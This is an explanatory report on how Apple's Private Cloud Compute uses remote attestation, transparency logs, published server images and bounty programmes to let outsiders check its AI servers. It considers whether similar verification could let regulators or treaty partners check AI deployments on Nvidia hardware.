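# Apple's Private Cloud Compute transparency log as a model for verifying AI systems on Nvidia hardware

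## What Apple's Private Cloud Compute does and the terms it depends on

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is Apple's server system for AI requests that are too large to run on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple announced it on 10 June 2024 and opened it to all outside researchers on 24 October that year. Unusually, the user's device checks the server's software before sending it any data. Apple publishes the software and records it in a public log, and its devices send data only to servers running software in that log. In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Nvidia GPUs in Google's data centres, the first time it had run on chips other than Apple's. This raises the question of whether outsiders could check other AI systems on Nvidia hardware in the same way.

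### The problem Apple set out to solve

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipient of a message hold the keys, so the company running the messaging service cannot read it. An AI server cannot work this way, because a model needs the text of an email to summarise it. Apple states in *Private Cloud Compute*, the post that announced the system, that AI hardware in the data centre needs unencrypted access to the request and the personal data that comes with it. Homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating on data without decrypting it, would in principle avoid this. But the security firm Trail of Bits, in *PCC* (2024), a review written in the week of the announcement, judged it still too slow for models of this size at cloud scale.

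The user therefore depends on the operator of the machines to behave well once it has the data. Apple gives three reasons why outsiders cannot ordinarily confirm that it does. First, a provider that promises not to log requests may add routine logging in a later version of its software, and no researcher would be able to notice. Second, providers rarely describe the software they run, and even if all of it were open source, a phone would have no widely deployed way to tell whether the server was running that source or a modified copy. Third, administrators keep powerful emergency access for outages and can copy user data while trying to fix a failing server. The day after the announcement, the programmer Willison (2024) identified the central question as how outside experts can know that the data centre is running the software they audited.

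### One server, one phone

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the PCC software on Macs and iPhones and found that summarising an email happens in the cloud, while proofreading stays on the device. The system makes that choice in the background, and the user has no setting that keeps everything local.

The server that will do the work starts from a software image, a file containing the operating system and all the programs it loads. Anyone can run that file through a cryptographic hash function to get a short string of fixed length, say one beginning 7c1e, called the image's *measurement*. The same file always gives the same measurement, but changing a single bit gives an unrelated one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same measurement.

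A measurement is of little use to the phone if it comes from the software under suspicion, since a malicious program could report 7c1e. The hardware therefore has to authenticate the measurement. While the server starts, protected components hash each layer of software before it runs, and a key that never leaves the chip signs the result. This signed statement of what software a machine has loaded, which can be checked at a distance, is called *remote attestation*. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's general account of the technique, describes a cascade in which code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the core of the operating system, and each further layer can measure the next.

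Nothing measures the first component in that cascade, which is called the *root of trust* because everything else in the attestation depends on it. The phone has to rely on someone's assurance about it, usually a manufacturer's certificate for the key inside the chip. An operator who could extract the key, or get the chip to sign a false statement, could report 7c1e for any software, and the phone could not detect it.

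The operator's administrators are a separate concern because they can interfere with a machine after it has started. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine, including its administrators. Running work inside TEEs, with attestation of what runs there, is called *confidential computing*. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), traces the demand for TEEs to cloud computing, where the hardware's owner has privileged access to a chip running somebody else's software. On its original PCC servers, Apple achieved similar protection by removing the administrator's tools from the whole server and including all the code on it in the attestation, rather than by isolating part of a shared machine. The version on Nvidia GPUs does use confidential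 computing.

The phone now compares the signed measurement, 7c1e, with the *reference values*, which are the measurements that approved software should produce. Apple publishes these in a *transparency log*, a public list, rather than sending phones a private one. Apple can add entries to the log but cannot remove or change one without detection, because short lists of hashes let anyone check whether an entry is present and whether an old entry has changed. If the log contains 7c1e, the phone encrypts the request so that only servers it has checked can read it. Otherwise, the phone sends that server nothing.

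If the operator adds a line to the server's software that saves a copy of every email, the altered image has a new measurement, say b204. Phones won't send emails to a server running that image unless b204 is in the log. Logging it leaves a lasting public record, and since Apple has promised to publish the image behind every entry, a researcher may find the added line. The operator can still write bad software, but running it secretly on real requests is difficult, provided that the root of trust is secure and somebody reads what the operator publishes.

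### Apple's five requirements

Apple set five requirements for Private Cloud Compute in 2024 and kept all five in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the post that announced the move to Nvidia GPUs.

1. Stateless computation: PCC may use personal data only to answer the request and must keep none of it afterwards, not even for debugging. One supporting measure is that each server picks new random keys for its data storage at every restart, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable.
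2. Enforceable guarantees: technical limits, rather than staff policy, must hold up the promises. PCC cannot rely for privacy on outside equipment such as load balancers, so Apple gives that equipment no keys to the requests.
3. No privileged runtime access: Apple's own staff must have no way round the protections, even during a serious outage. The servers have no remote shell, and only logs and metrics specified in advance can leave them.
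4. Non-targetability: an attacker who wants one particular person's data must have to attack the system broadly, and so risk discovery. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, and the load balancer picks servers without knowing who is asking.
5. Verifiable transparency: researchers must be able to check the privacy and security guarantees, and to confirm that the production servers run the same software they inspected.

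The first four requirements describe how a private AI service should behave. The fifth covers how an outsider could check whether it does, and it is the one that could also apply to a system with quite different rules.

### What attestation, the log, refusal and inspection each contribute

Attestation establishes only what a server is running. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out that a backdoor in the firmware could expose user data without affecting anything attestation checks. Attestation would still pass because the backdoor would be part of the firmware the manufacturer shipped.

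The log shows which software the operator has made public, but on its own it does not show whether the operator is using that software. According to the same paper, review depends on attestation because without it users cannot tell whether a given machine is running the reviewed version, and nobody can hold the reviewer to account for the verdict.

A device that makes the check refuses to send data to a server whose attestation doesn't match a log entry, so the operator immediately loses access to that device's data. Without this refusal, a researcher might compare attestations with log entries afterwards and publish a complaint about any mismatch. The refusal is why Apple describes even its promise to publish software as an enforceable guarantee. Dittmar and colleagues confirmed from the outside that the program handling PCC requests on Apple's devices validates the server's attestation.

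People need to inspect the published software because a hash in a log doesn't show what a program does. In *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, Husain and Nguyen (2026) demonstrated this on a small scale with two servers that processed photographs, modelled loosely on a PCC service that develops authenticated camera images. One server only processed the pictures, while the other also kept a gradient from each one, the set of numbers a neural network would use to learn from it. Both servers had valid attestations and logged measurements, and they returned byte-for-byte identical files for 27 photographs. Yet the researchers could reconstruct the second server's input, a version of the photograph 64 pixels square, almost perfectly from about 48 kilobytes of retained data.

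The experiment used simulated attestation, and the researchers approved both programs for the log themselves, so it is not evidence that Apple keeps any data. It does show that a rule requiring valid attestation and presence in the log admits any program that somebody has put in the log. The client in the experiment could not tell the two servers apart by their behaviour, so someone has to inspect the image to find the extra code.

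A milder case has turned up in PCC itself. Apple's devices attach one-time tokens to a user's requests so that the requests can't be linked to one another. Dittmar and colleagues found that each token comes with an extra value that ties it to a longer-lived token on the device. Anyone holding both tokens and the extra value could work out which requests belong together. Apple limits the risk by giving all three only to the server that processes the request. After the researchers reported this and several other weaknesses, Apple clarified its documentation but didn't change the protocol. The linking value was in source code that Apple had published, so attestation and logging would not flag it, and people had to read the code to find it.

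### Why AI governance researchers are interested

A regulator who wants to check an AI developer is in much the same position as an iPhone owner using Private Cloud Compute. Someone else owns the computers and makes claims about what they run, and an ordinary inspection of the building would not show whether those claims are true. A treaty partner is in an even worse position because the computers are in another country.

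*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, gives an example of a rule that would need such checks. States might agree that powerful models can go into wide use only after tests show their risks are manageable, and someone would then have to check that the model in use is the one that passed. Participants at a workshop on AI verification gave this problem considerable attention, and the workshop report, *AViD Workshop 2026*, calls proving which version of a model is running both technically tractable and commercially useful. A model's weights are stored as files, so a machine can measure them in the same way as the server image in the example.

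Attestation is also attractive because it offers a way to prove something about a computation without revealing all of it, and developers and states will not hand over their models to be checked. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a scheme in which the developer's hardware produces the attestation and the regulator checks it. The regulator learns agreed facts about the work but not the model's architecture, training data or weights. An article in Lawfare makes a similar case for an AI treaty between the United States and China, in which one side would run agreed code on its private data and the other would see only the result and proof that the right code produced it.

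Baker and colleagues are more cautious about how soon this could work between rivals. They count security features built into AI chips as one of six possible layers of verification, alongside external monitoring devices and human sources such as whistleblowers. They think the chip layer could give the clearest view of what AI chips are doing, but that it faces unsolved technical problems and severe security problems, including suppliers that one side does not trust. They also distinguish checking a party's declared uses of computing from making sure it has no undeclared ones. PCC helps mainly with the first, because a phone receives information only about the server that answers it, not about any other machine Apple might own.

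### The parties, and how many of them are Apple

Three parties matter most here. The *operator* runs the machines and makes the claims. The *relying party* checks an attestation and then decides whether to send data or release a key. The *inspector* examines the published software and judges whether it does what the operator promised. Birkholz and colleagues add two more roles, one for vouching for the hardware and one for supplying the reference values. They also allow one organisation to hold several roles, and Apple holds most of them in PCC.

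| Role | In PCC on Apple's own chips | Under a rule for AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Apple | The developer, or a state |
| Vouches for the hardware | Apple | The chip maker, such as Nvidia |
| Approves the software and publishes the log | Apple | Open to negotiation |
| Relying party | The user's device, running Apple's software | A regulator, treaty partner or customer |
| Inspector | Outside researchers, largely with Apple's tools | A regulator's staff or an agreed auditor |

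Apple also wrote the check that runs on the phone, though *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, its October 2024 post opening the system to researchers, released source code for it. A third party runs the relay, and an observer from outside Apple monitors the checks on new servers as they arrive in the data centre. The Nvidia version adds hardware from Nvidia, Intel and Google, but Apple keeps complete control of the PCC software there, and Apple devices trust only what Apple has approved. In the first week, Trail of Bits warned that attestation would give users "only limited guarantees" because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys".

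This matters less to an iPhone owner, because she already trusts Apple with the phone. If Apple were willing to forge attestations, it could more easily read the email before it left the phone. PCC protects her against intruders, careless or dishonest staff, and later unannounced changes of policy. A regulator starts without that trust and may be dealing with an operator that has good reason to cheat. If the developer also made the chips, kept the log and wrote the checking software, the regulator would have to take the developer's word at every step.

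## Publishing the server software and letting outsiders inspect it

An operator that wants outsiders to check its servers has to decide how much of the software to release. It can release only the binaries, the machine-code files the servers run. It can add some or all of the source code, the readable text from which programmers build the binaries. Or it can release the source with a *reproducible build*, a process that lets anyone with the source produce exactly the same binaries. The choice determines how much an inspector can confirm, because attestation measures the binaries, not the source.

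### What an inspector can confirm

Suppose Apple released only the image with the measurement 7c1e. An inspector could hash the file, get 7c1e and confirm that it was the software phones accept. She could run it and watch what it did. She could also translate the machine code back into a rough form of source, which is slow, especially if the developer has removed function and variable names. She might then find a line that copies every email, but it would be much harder to show that no such line exists anywhere in an operating system.

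The source code Apple chose to release would speed up an outside inspector's work on those parts of the software. But even with all of the source, she could not prove that the servers' binaries came from it, because two builds of the same source often differ. Details such as the time of the build can end up in the binary. If she compiled the source and got the hash 91fa instead of 7c1e, she could not tell whether the cause was an innocent difference or an added line of code.

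If the build is reproducible, she can compile the source herself, get 7c1e and know that the servers run software built from the source she read. She needs to use the operator's exact tools and settings, which are recorded in what *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* calls a provenance statement. She still relies on the compiler, which could insert a backdoor, so reviewers have to examine it too. Where rebuilding is impractical, an independent service can build the binary and sign a statement of what went into it. Google's open-source Oak project has such a builder on GitHub, which Microsoft owns, so Google does not control the build machines.

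The same paper sorts systems into three levels according to who reviews the code:

- At level 1, the operator's own staff review the code, sign an endorsement of the binary's hash and put it in a public log. Outsiders see none of the code, but the operator cannot later disown a release.
- At level 2, outside firms or regulators also get the source, build it themselves and sign their verdicts. This level needs reproducible builds or an independent builder.
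- At level 3, the source is public and anyone can do the same.

Even level 3 doesn't guarantee that anyone will find a flaw quickly. The paper's examples include Heartbleed and Log4Shell, two serious flaws in open-source projects with large communities.

### What Apple publishes, and when

Apple does not exactly match any of these levels. It makes its binaries available to everyone, which goes well beyond level 1, but it does not provide the full source code or the reproducible builds that the higher levels require.

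Apple has promised to publish every production image, including the operating system, applications and all other relevant executables. For the first time on any Apple platform, the images include two pieces of startup software in readable form: the bootloader and the firmware of the Secure Enclave, the protected processor that guards a node's keys. Inspectors have good reason to want both, since a flaw in startup software can undermine everything that loads after it.

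The published source code covers much less. Apple released selected components under a licence that limits their use to analysis. They include the code that creates and checks attestations, the program on the user's device that handles PCC requests, the filter that controls which log messages may leave a node, and the research tools.

Apple's builds were still not reproducible on 30 June 2026, when Dittmar and colleagues presented their study. The binaries also lack symbols, the names that would help an inspector navigate the code. An outsider can therefore use Apple's source code as a guide to the binaries but cannot prove that the two correspond.

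In one case, reading the source alone would have given the wrong idea of how the live service behaved. Each request carries a long-lived token showing that the device may use PCC, and in the published source, the node checks the token's signature. Dittmar and colleagues overwrote the signature with zeros, and the service still answered the request. They concluded that the check exists but Apple has apparently not switched it on. The immediate harm is small because an attacker would still need a valid one-time token.

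According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, the July 2026 contents of Apple's security guide list node settings that can change while the software is running. An inspector may therefore need a node's settings as well as its code to predict what the node will do.

Inspection can also come late, because Apple publishes each image within 90 days of adding it to the log, or once relevant software updates are available, whichever is sooner. Suppose Apple logs b204, the image that secretly copies emails, on 1 March. Phones can start sending it requests that day, but Apple may wait until 30 May to publish it. The copying could then go on for three months before inspectors are able to discover it.

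The log does limit what Apple can do during the wait. The entry fixes the measurement in advance, so a cleaned-up image published in May would not hash to b204. If Apple published nothing, anyone could notice that the log had an entry with no matching file. But a phone could not enforce the 90-day deadline, because it has to accept logged software before the image is published. The rule therefore deters an operator that fears later exposure, but it does not protect data that users have already sent.

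Some delay is reasonable because PCC's operating system shares its foundations with those of the iPhone and Mac, so an image could reveal a flaw that Apple had fixed on its servers but not yet on its customers' devices. This is probably why the rule mentions software updates. The transparency framework addresses a similar problem at level 2, where waiting for an outside review could delay an urgent fix. It suggests that the operator release the fix at once, with a signed promise that a reviewer will certify it by a given date. Apple's deadline applies only to publishing the image, not to inspecting it.

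Apple also notes in its bounty rules that the PCC server software has no beta releases, so the public cannot examine a trial version before the software handles real requests. That may be tolerable for a privacy service, but if an AI rule required certain checks before a developer could deploy a system, inspectors would need the software in advance.

### The research environment and the bounties

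Apple's main tool for inspectors is the Virtual Research Environment, which runs the node software in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) on an ordinary Mac. At its launch in October 2024, it needed a Mac with Apple's own processor and at least 16 GB of memory. Apple says researchers can use it to browse the releases in the log, check that the log is consistent, download the binaries, start a release, send it AI requests, and modify or debug the software. By July 2026, Apple's guide also described how researchers could replace some of PCC's applications with stand-ins they control to provoke unusual behaviour.

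Most of the programs run in the virtual machine exactly as they would on a real node, but Apple changed the startup process and the kernel, the core of the operating system, to make them work there. A simulated Secure Enclave replaces the physical one, and demonstration models replace those that serve users. Outsiders can therefore use the virtual machine to find mistakes in the node's programs, but not to detect a tampered chip or see what a particular machine in a data centre is doing.

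It also leaves out the services around the node. Dittmar and colleagues found that they could use the same "one-time" token for two to five requests. A gateway in front of the nodes checks for reused tokens, so the researchers had to test the live service to find this. Apple offered no supported way to send the service custom requests, so they had to turn off security protections on a Mac and intercept Apple's own programs. They also ran into limits on how many requests each device could make.

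In June 2026, Apple promised better access to the version on Nvidia GPUs. It said it would publish all the binaries and research tools, and give researchers access to live nodes in a research mode through its bounty programme. It did not promise reproducible builds. However, part of the new system will be more open than the original. According to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), Apple and Google built an open-source host stack for it, which is the software on the physical machine underneath the isolated virtual one.

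The bounty programme pays outsiders who find flaws. In the 2024 announcement, Apple set these maximum rewards:

| What the researcher demonstrates | Maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Running any code with any privileges, through a remote attack | $1,000,000 |
| Obtaining a user's request data outside PCC's protected area, through a remote attack | $250,000 |
| Obtaining such data from a privileged position on the network | $150,000 |
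| Running code that the attestation does not cover | $100,000 |
| Accidental disclosure caused by a deployment or configuration mistake | $50,000 |

These amounts reflect Apple's concern for its users' privacy, and a regulator would probably rank the flaws differently. Apple's top reward for finding a way to run code outside the attestation is a tenth of its largest reward, yet such code would break the link between the log and the machine, which every other check depends on.

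The rules also give Apple a good deal of control over what the public learns. Apple pays only the first person to send a complete report, and nothing to anyone who discloses a flaw before Apple releases a fix. It says it resolves most reports within 90 days but sets no date after which a researcher may publish and still be paid. Researchers can give up the money and publish anyway. Dittmar and colleagues, for instance, published weaknesses that Apple had not fixed.

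### A serious flaw in correctly logged software

The clearest example of outside inspection working is the discovery of CVE-2026-20685, a flaw in the code that sets up a PCC node. A researcher named Drinor found it using the Virtual Research Environment, and Apple paid $150,000 for the report. The security company Sentry described the flaw in *Beyond Prompt Injection* in July 2026.

When a node starts, a setup program fetches the node's settings, then downloads and unpacks the packages containing the rest of the software. The program has full control of the machine at this stage, and the services that enforce PCC's usual protections are not yet running. Drinor found that the program did not properly check where the files in some packages would end up, so a malicious package could put files in places it should not have been able to reach. The function for validating the packages' configuration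 was empty in the published source.

In the research environment, Drinor used the flaw to redirect the node's telemetry, the operational data it reports about itself and its AI work, to an outside server. Sentry says this compromised PCC's privacy and security guarantees. Apple's advisory, which appears in MITRE's public record *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), says only that an attacker "in a privileged network position" might have been able to leak sensitive information. Neither account describes an attack on a production node or the theft of anyone's data. The US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the flaw 6.5 out of 10 (medium severity) and listed no known exploitation. Apple fixed it by improving validation in PCC release 5E290.3, and the record became public on 18 May 2026.

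The attacker would have needed to control the settings or packages that a node receives as it starts, which someone with only an iPhone could not have done by sending a request. This is reassuring for Apple's customers, because it limits the threat to people who already have deep access to the network, but it would be much less reassuring to a regulator, because the operator under inspection owns the network and already has that access.

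The flaw was in Apple's genuine software, so a node running the affected release would have passed the phones' checks and received users' data. MITRE's record lists every release before the fix as affected. If that is literally true, phones had been accepting flawed software since PCC began. The log and attestation worked as intended throughout, but finding the flaw still took a person who could run the published image and read some of its source.

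### Reviews that the operator pays for

Apple's programme relies on outsiders choosing to inspect the software. Google and Meta have also paid security firms to examine their similar services. Google's Private AI Compute uses the company's own AI chips to answer requests from phones. Meta's Private Processing summarises WhatsApp messages using confidential computing on AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs, so its hardware is closer than Google's to that of the new version of PCC.

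*Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) is the security firm NCC Group's report on the Google system. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) is Trail of Bits' report on the WhatsApp system. NCC Group (2025) separately reviewed WhatsApp's message summaries. The counts for WhatsApp come from Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) and Heise's *Writing Help*.

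| Review | Effort | Scope | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues on Google | Ten consultants, 100 person-days | Architecture, encryption, attestation, the relay that hides users' addresses, the log and the front-end server | Several, with the most notable mostly rated low |
| Hess and colleagues on WhatsApp | Six consultants, 12 weeks' effort | Design, infrastructure and code | 28: 8 high, 4 medium, 4 low, 12 informational |
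| NCC Group on WhatsApp | Not stated | Mainly source code, including attestation, GPU settings and the model's instructions | 21 |

The Google review found that timing patterns in the relay might reveal a user's identity under particular conditions. It also found ways to overload parts of the system. Google said it was working on the overload problems. It did not promise a change for the timing problem, arguing that traffic from many simultaneous users already made the attack difficult.

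More importantly for verification, Anderson and colleagues thought the system protected users well against a rogue employee, but not against a decision by Google as a whole. Google designs the chips and runs the central service that tells the other servers which machines to trust, so the company could authorise a modified server that copied user data. The reviewers considered this unavoidable and knew of no commercially reasonable protection that Google had failed to use.

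The WhatsApp findings were more serious. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the eight high-severity flaws could have let attackers bypass the system's privacy guarantees. In one, nothing guaranteed that an attestation was fresh, which may let an attacker present an old attestation as if it described the machine's current state. Another finding concerned whether outsiders could reproduce and examine the server images. The security blog flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff* argues that Apple has the same gap.

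CyberInsider's *WhatsApp private inference pre-launch audit uncovered critical flaws* (2026) reports that Meta addressed all 28 issues before releasing the feature. "Addressed" can mean accepting a minor risk rather than removing it, so Trail of Bits' follow-up review of the fixes is better evidence. NCC Group also retested the fixes for its own findings.

Google's service is not necessarily safer just because its reviewers found less. NCC Group's work for Google excluded the AMD-based platform for confidential computing and the phone apps, and the firm noted limits to its coverage of several other components. Fifteen of the 100 days went to preparing the public report.

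Paid reviewers have advantages that Apple's volunteers lack. Google gave NCC Group documentation, pointers to the relevant code and a dedicated chat with its staff. WhatsApp's reviewers caught the worst flaws before anyone's messages were at risk. But the operator agrees the scope with the reviewers and pays them, and the public may wait a long time for the results. Trail of Bits' report on WhatsApp is dated 26 August 2025 but did not come out until 7 April 2026.

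A review also goes out of date when the software changes. The transparency framework criticizes an audit of Amazon's Nitro system on related grounds, because nothing technical guaranteed that the audited design was the one in use. At level 2, a reviewer would sign a verdict on a particular binary, so anyone could compare that binary's hash with a server's attestation. When Google launched Private AI Compute, it published hashes of its server binaries and said outsiders would be able to inspect more of the code and binaries later. Google described the external audit as a foundation for deeper independent checks. Trail of Bits lists a further review of the system, dated September 2026.

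### How to tell whether an inspection programme is real

An operator can announce research tools, rewards and audits without giving anyone a realistic chance of catching it misbehaving. A regulator or customer could look for the following signs.

1. Inspectors have the exact binary that the servers attest to, not just its hash. If the software has to stay secret, a few inspectors could examine it under a confidentiality agreement, but they would still need that binary.
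2. They get it early enough to matter. For a rule about what a developer may deploy, this means before deployment. Where the operator has a deadline for publishing, somebody outside the company should be checking for log entries that have passed it without an image.
3. They can rebuild the binary from source, or an independent builder can do it for them. PCC did not meet this test in mid-2026.
4. They can test production machines as well as simulations, and the operator does not choose only friendly researchers. Apple's promised research mode will be a good test, since access will run through its own bounty programme.
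5. They can publish after a fixed period even if the operator has not fixed the problem or disagrees that there is one.
6. The published record includes serious findings, what the operator did about each of them and what the reviewers did not examine. A complex system that has run for a year without a single serious finding has more likely had too few inspectors than no flaws.

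## Recording every release in a log that cannot be quietly rewritten

Inspectors can examine only the releases they know about. If Apple listed its releases on an ordinary web page, it could run b204, the image that copies emails, for a week and then delete its entry. It could also show researchers a copy of the page that never included the entry. With a transparency log, anyone who saved a single hash from an earlier version can detect the deletion. The doctored copy is harder to detect, because people who were shown different versions have to compare them, either with each other or through an independent party.

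### How eight releases become one hash

Transparency logs generally store their entries in a *Merkle tree*, a tree of hashes. Suppose Apple has logged eight releases. The log operator hashes each entry to get H1 to H8. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four, and repeats the step until only one hash remains, called the *root*.

```
                      root
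               /                \
          H1-4                    H5-8
        /      \                /      \
     H1-2      H3-4          H5-6      H7-8
     /  \      /  \          /  \      /  \
    H1  H2    H3  H4        H5  H6    H7  H8
```

The operator then signs the root. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) describes a scheme for software packages in which the operator signs the root together with the number of entries, the time and an identifier for the log.

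Changing one bit of release 3 changes H3, and with it H3-4, H1-4 and the root. The 32-byte root therefore fixes the contents and order of all eight entries, and an operator that has signed it cannot later deny signing it.

*RFC 9162* has the log operator put a 0 byte in front of each entry before hashing it, and a 1 byte in front of each pair of hashes. Without these prefixes, someone could pass off a pair of hashes from inside the tree as an entry.

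### Checking one entry and checking the history

Suppose release 3 is the image 7c1e. A researcher who has its entry and the signed root can confirm that it is in the log without seeing the other seven. The operator sends her an inclusion proof of three hashes: H4, H1-2 and H5-8. She then works up the tree:

1. She hashes the entry for 7c1e to get H3.
2. She hashes H3 with H4 to get H3-4.
3. She hashes H1-2 with H3-4 to get H1-4.
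4. She hashes H1-4 with H5-8 and compares the result with the signed root.

If the two match, 7c1e is in the log. An operator that had never logged it would have to find three hashes that produced the signed root, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

A consistency proof shows that Apple has only added releases to the log. Suppose the researcher saved the root, H1-4, when the log had four releases. Now that it has eight, Apple has to send her only one hash, H5-8. She hashes H1-4 and H5-8 together and compares the result with the new root. If Apple had meanwhile replaced release 3 with a cleaned-up version, the hash of the new tree's left half would no longer be H1-4, and Apple could not find a substitute for H5-8 that made her result match.

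Going from four entries to eight is unusually convenient because the first four fill exactly half of the new tree. In an example from Laurie and colleagues, going from three entries to seven takes four hashes.

The proofs stay short as the log grows, because doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. For a log of about a million entries, an inclusion proof takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, while a list of all the hashes would take about 32 megabytes. A consistency proof for the same log would need at most 21 hashes.

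### What Certificate Transparency was built to catch

transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* traces the technique to Certificate Transparency, a system for website certificates that began more than a decade ago. A browser relies on a certificate to tell it that it has reached, say, a bank's real website. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates and are supposed to give them only to a site's rightful owner. An authority that makes a mistake, or that an attacker has broken into, can issue a valid certificate for the bank's address to an impostor. The bank would have no reason to know.

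Under Certificate Transparency, certificate authorities record the certificates they issue in public logs, so a bank can watch for any in its name that it did not request. Laurie and colleagues write that the logs "do not themselves prevent misissuance", so an impostor's certificate works until somebody notices it and has it revoked. If an authority is at fault, browser makers can stop accepting its certificates.

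transparency.dev compares a log with a shop's security cameras. If someone is watching the screens, staff may catch the thief at the door, but if nobody looks until the next stock count, the recording only helps them work out what happened. PCC can be closer to the second case, since phones may use b204 for weeks before Apple has to publish the image.

PCC also lacks the separate enforcer that the certificate system has. Browser makers can stop trusting a dishonest certificate authority, but Apple writes the software that determines which servers an iPhone trusts. Anyone who caught Apple cheating would have to rely on publicity, customers and the courts.

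### The checks that a log needs

"Verifying a log" can refer to several checks, and transparency.dev warns that people often do some of them and believe they have done them all.

| Check | Who can do it | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion: this release is in the log | The user's device | The device accepts software that never entered the public record |
| Consistency: the log has only grown | Anyone who saved an earlier root | The operator removes or replaces an entry after using it |
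| One shared view: everyone sees the same log | Independent parties, or users who compare roots | The operator shows one log to users and another to researchers |
| Acceptable entries: the logged software is what it should be | People able to judge the contents | Harmful software stays in the log and passes all the other checks |

Browsers usually skip the inclusion check. When an authority submits a certificate, the log returns a signed timestamp that commits its operator to adding the certificate soon. Sachde (2024), in *Preventing transparency log key misuse with confidential computing*, explains that browsers accept the timestamp without checking with the log that the certificate was added, because checking every certificate would reveal which sites a person visits. Browsers require timestamps from two logs as a safeguard, but misbehaviour in a log run by the company WoSign still came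 to light only a year after the log had issued the timestamp in question.

If people check for inclusion, consistency and a shared view, nobody has to trust the log's operator. Someone still has to judge the entries, and who can do so depends on what the log contains. Only the bank knows whether it asked for a certificate, but anyone can check that the log of packages for the programming language Go never lists the same version of a package with two different hashes. The log for USB Armory, a small open-source computer, records the source version, the build tools and the resulting hash, so anyone can rebuild the firmware and compare.

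PCC's builds are not reproducible, so outsiders cannot do the USB Armory check, and only Apple can tell whether a log entry is a release it intended to make or one published by someone who has stolen its keys.

A *monitor* regularly reads a log's entries and looks for ones that should not be there. It has to download every entry, because an operator that runs a search service could omit incriminating entries from the results. The checking program for the Go log copies all the entries into a local database, confirms that the copy matches the signed root, and then keeps checking for new entries. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes a similar tool for Rekor, a public log of software signatures. The tool alerts developers when a new signature appears for a package they maintain, which may be the first sign that someone has taken over their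 release process.

An equally simple monitor for PCC could announce each new entry and raise an alarm if Apple missed its 90-day deadline. It could not detect an entry that Apple had kept out of the version of the log the monitor was reading.

### Split views and witnesses

To use b204 without researchers finding out, Apple could keep two versions of the log, one with b204 and one without, and sign the root of each. It would send a phone the root of the version with b204 and a valid inclusion proof. It would send researchers the other root, with valid consistency proofs from one week to the next. Every proof would check out, so the split view would go undetected unless the phone's root was compared with the researchers'.

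PCC's non-targetability requirement should make it harder for Apple to show a false log to one chosen person. But Apple would not need to target anyone if it could recognise researchers, show them a clean log, and show everyone else the false one.

Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs in Certificate Transparency cannot rule out that a log is presenting conflicting views of its tree to different parties, and conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party. Apple forbids these split views in its own programme for certificate logs.

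The usual remedy is *witnesses*, independent parties that sign the log's roots. Each witness stores the last root it signed. To get a new root signed, the operator sends it to the witness with a consistency proof, and the witness signs only if the proof shows that the new log extends the old one. A phone can then reject any root that lacks enough witness signatures. The idea is at least as old as *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015).

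After a witness has signed a root for the version without b204, the operator cannot give that witness a valid proof leading from that root to the version with b204. To maintain both versions, the operator would have to persuade some witnesses to cheat or find enough honest ones to support each version separately. Two different signed roots for the same number of entries would also prove to anyone that the operator had cheated.

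Witnesses have an easy job because they check only a root and a short proof, not the entries themselves. A witness learns nothing about the code from these, so it would sign a log full of malicious software. Witnesses therefore cannot replace monitors and inspectors.

Sachde proposes another approach, running the log itself inside a trusted execution environment. The signing key would work only for a published version of the log software that adds every entry correctly. To misuse the key, the operator would need help from its cloud provider and the chip maker. This could suit a commercial log but would appeal less to a state that distrusts the other side's chips.

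### What Apple's log contains and who controls it

Apple promises to log the measurements of all code running on PCC, and the log's entries describe releases. According to ConductAtlas's July 2026 record of Apple's security guide, an appendix explains how to construct a release from a secure boot ticket, the signed file that lists the startup software a machine may load. Apple approves code for each node individually, so the tickets presumably differ between nodes. The guide calls the conversion "canonicalization", which suggests that it removes those differences so that every node running a release matches the same entry.

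Apple runs the log, signs it and decides what goes in. AI Engineer's *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, a write-up of a talk by the entrepreneur Jonathan Mortensen, notes that only a restricted set of parties can write to it, whereas a certificate log accepts valid certificates from anyone. Apple has compared the design to that of its iMessage log, which helps users confirm that they have the right encryption keys for their contacts. Apple also keeps a separate ledger of the Google Cloud hardware in PCC.

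Apple also uses the log internally. A new node must pass five checks before it receives the certificate that lets it join PCC. In one of them, a program compares the node's measurements with the approved values in the log. The accounting firm Ernst & Young examined this process, and its *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) concludes that Apple's controls were effective in the year to 30 April 2026.

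That audit does not replace a witness. It covered how Apple prepares its servers, and the auditors gave no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services. They allow only Apple, members of its security research device programme and its business customers to rely on the result. Other people may read the report only if they agree not to rely on it.

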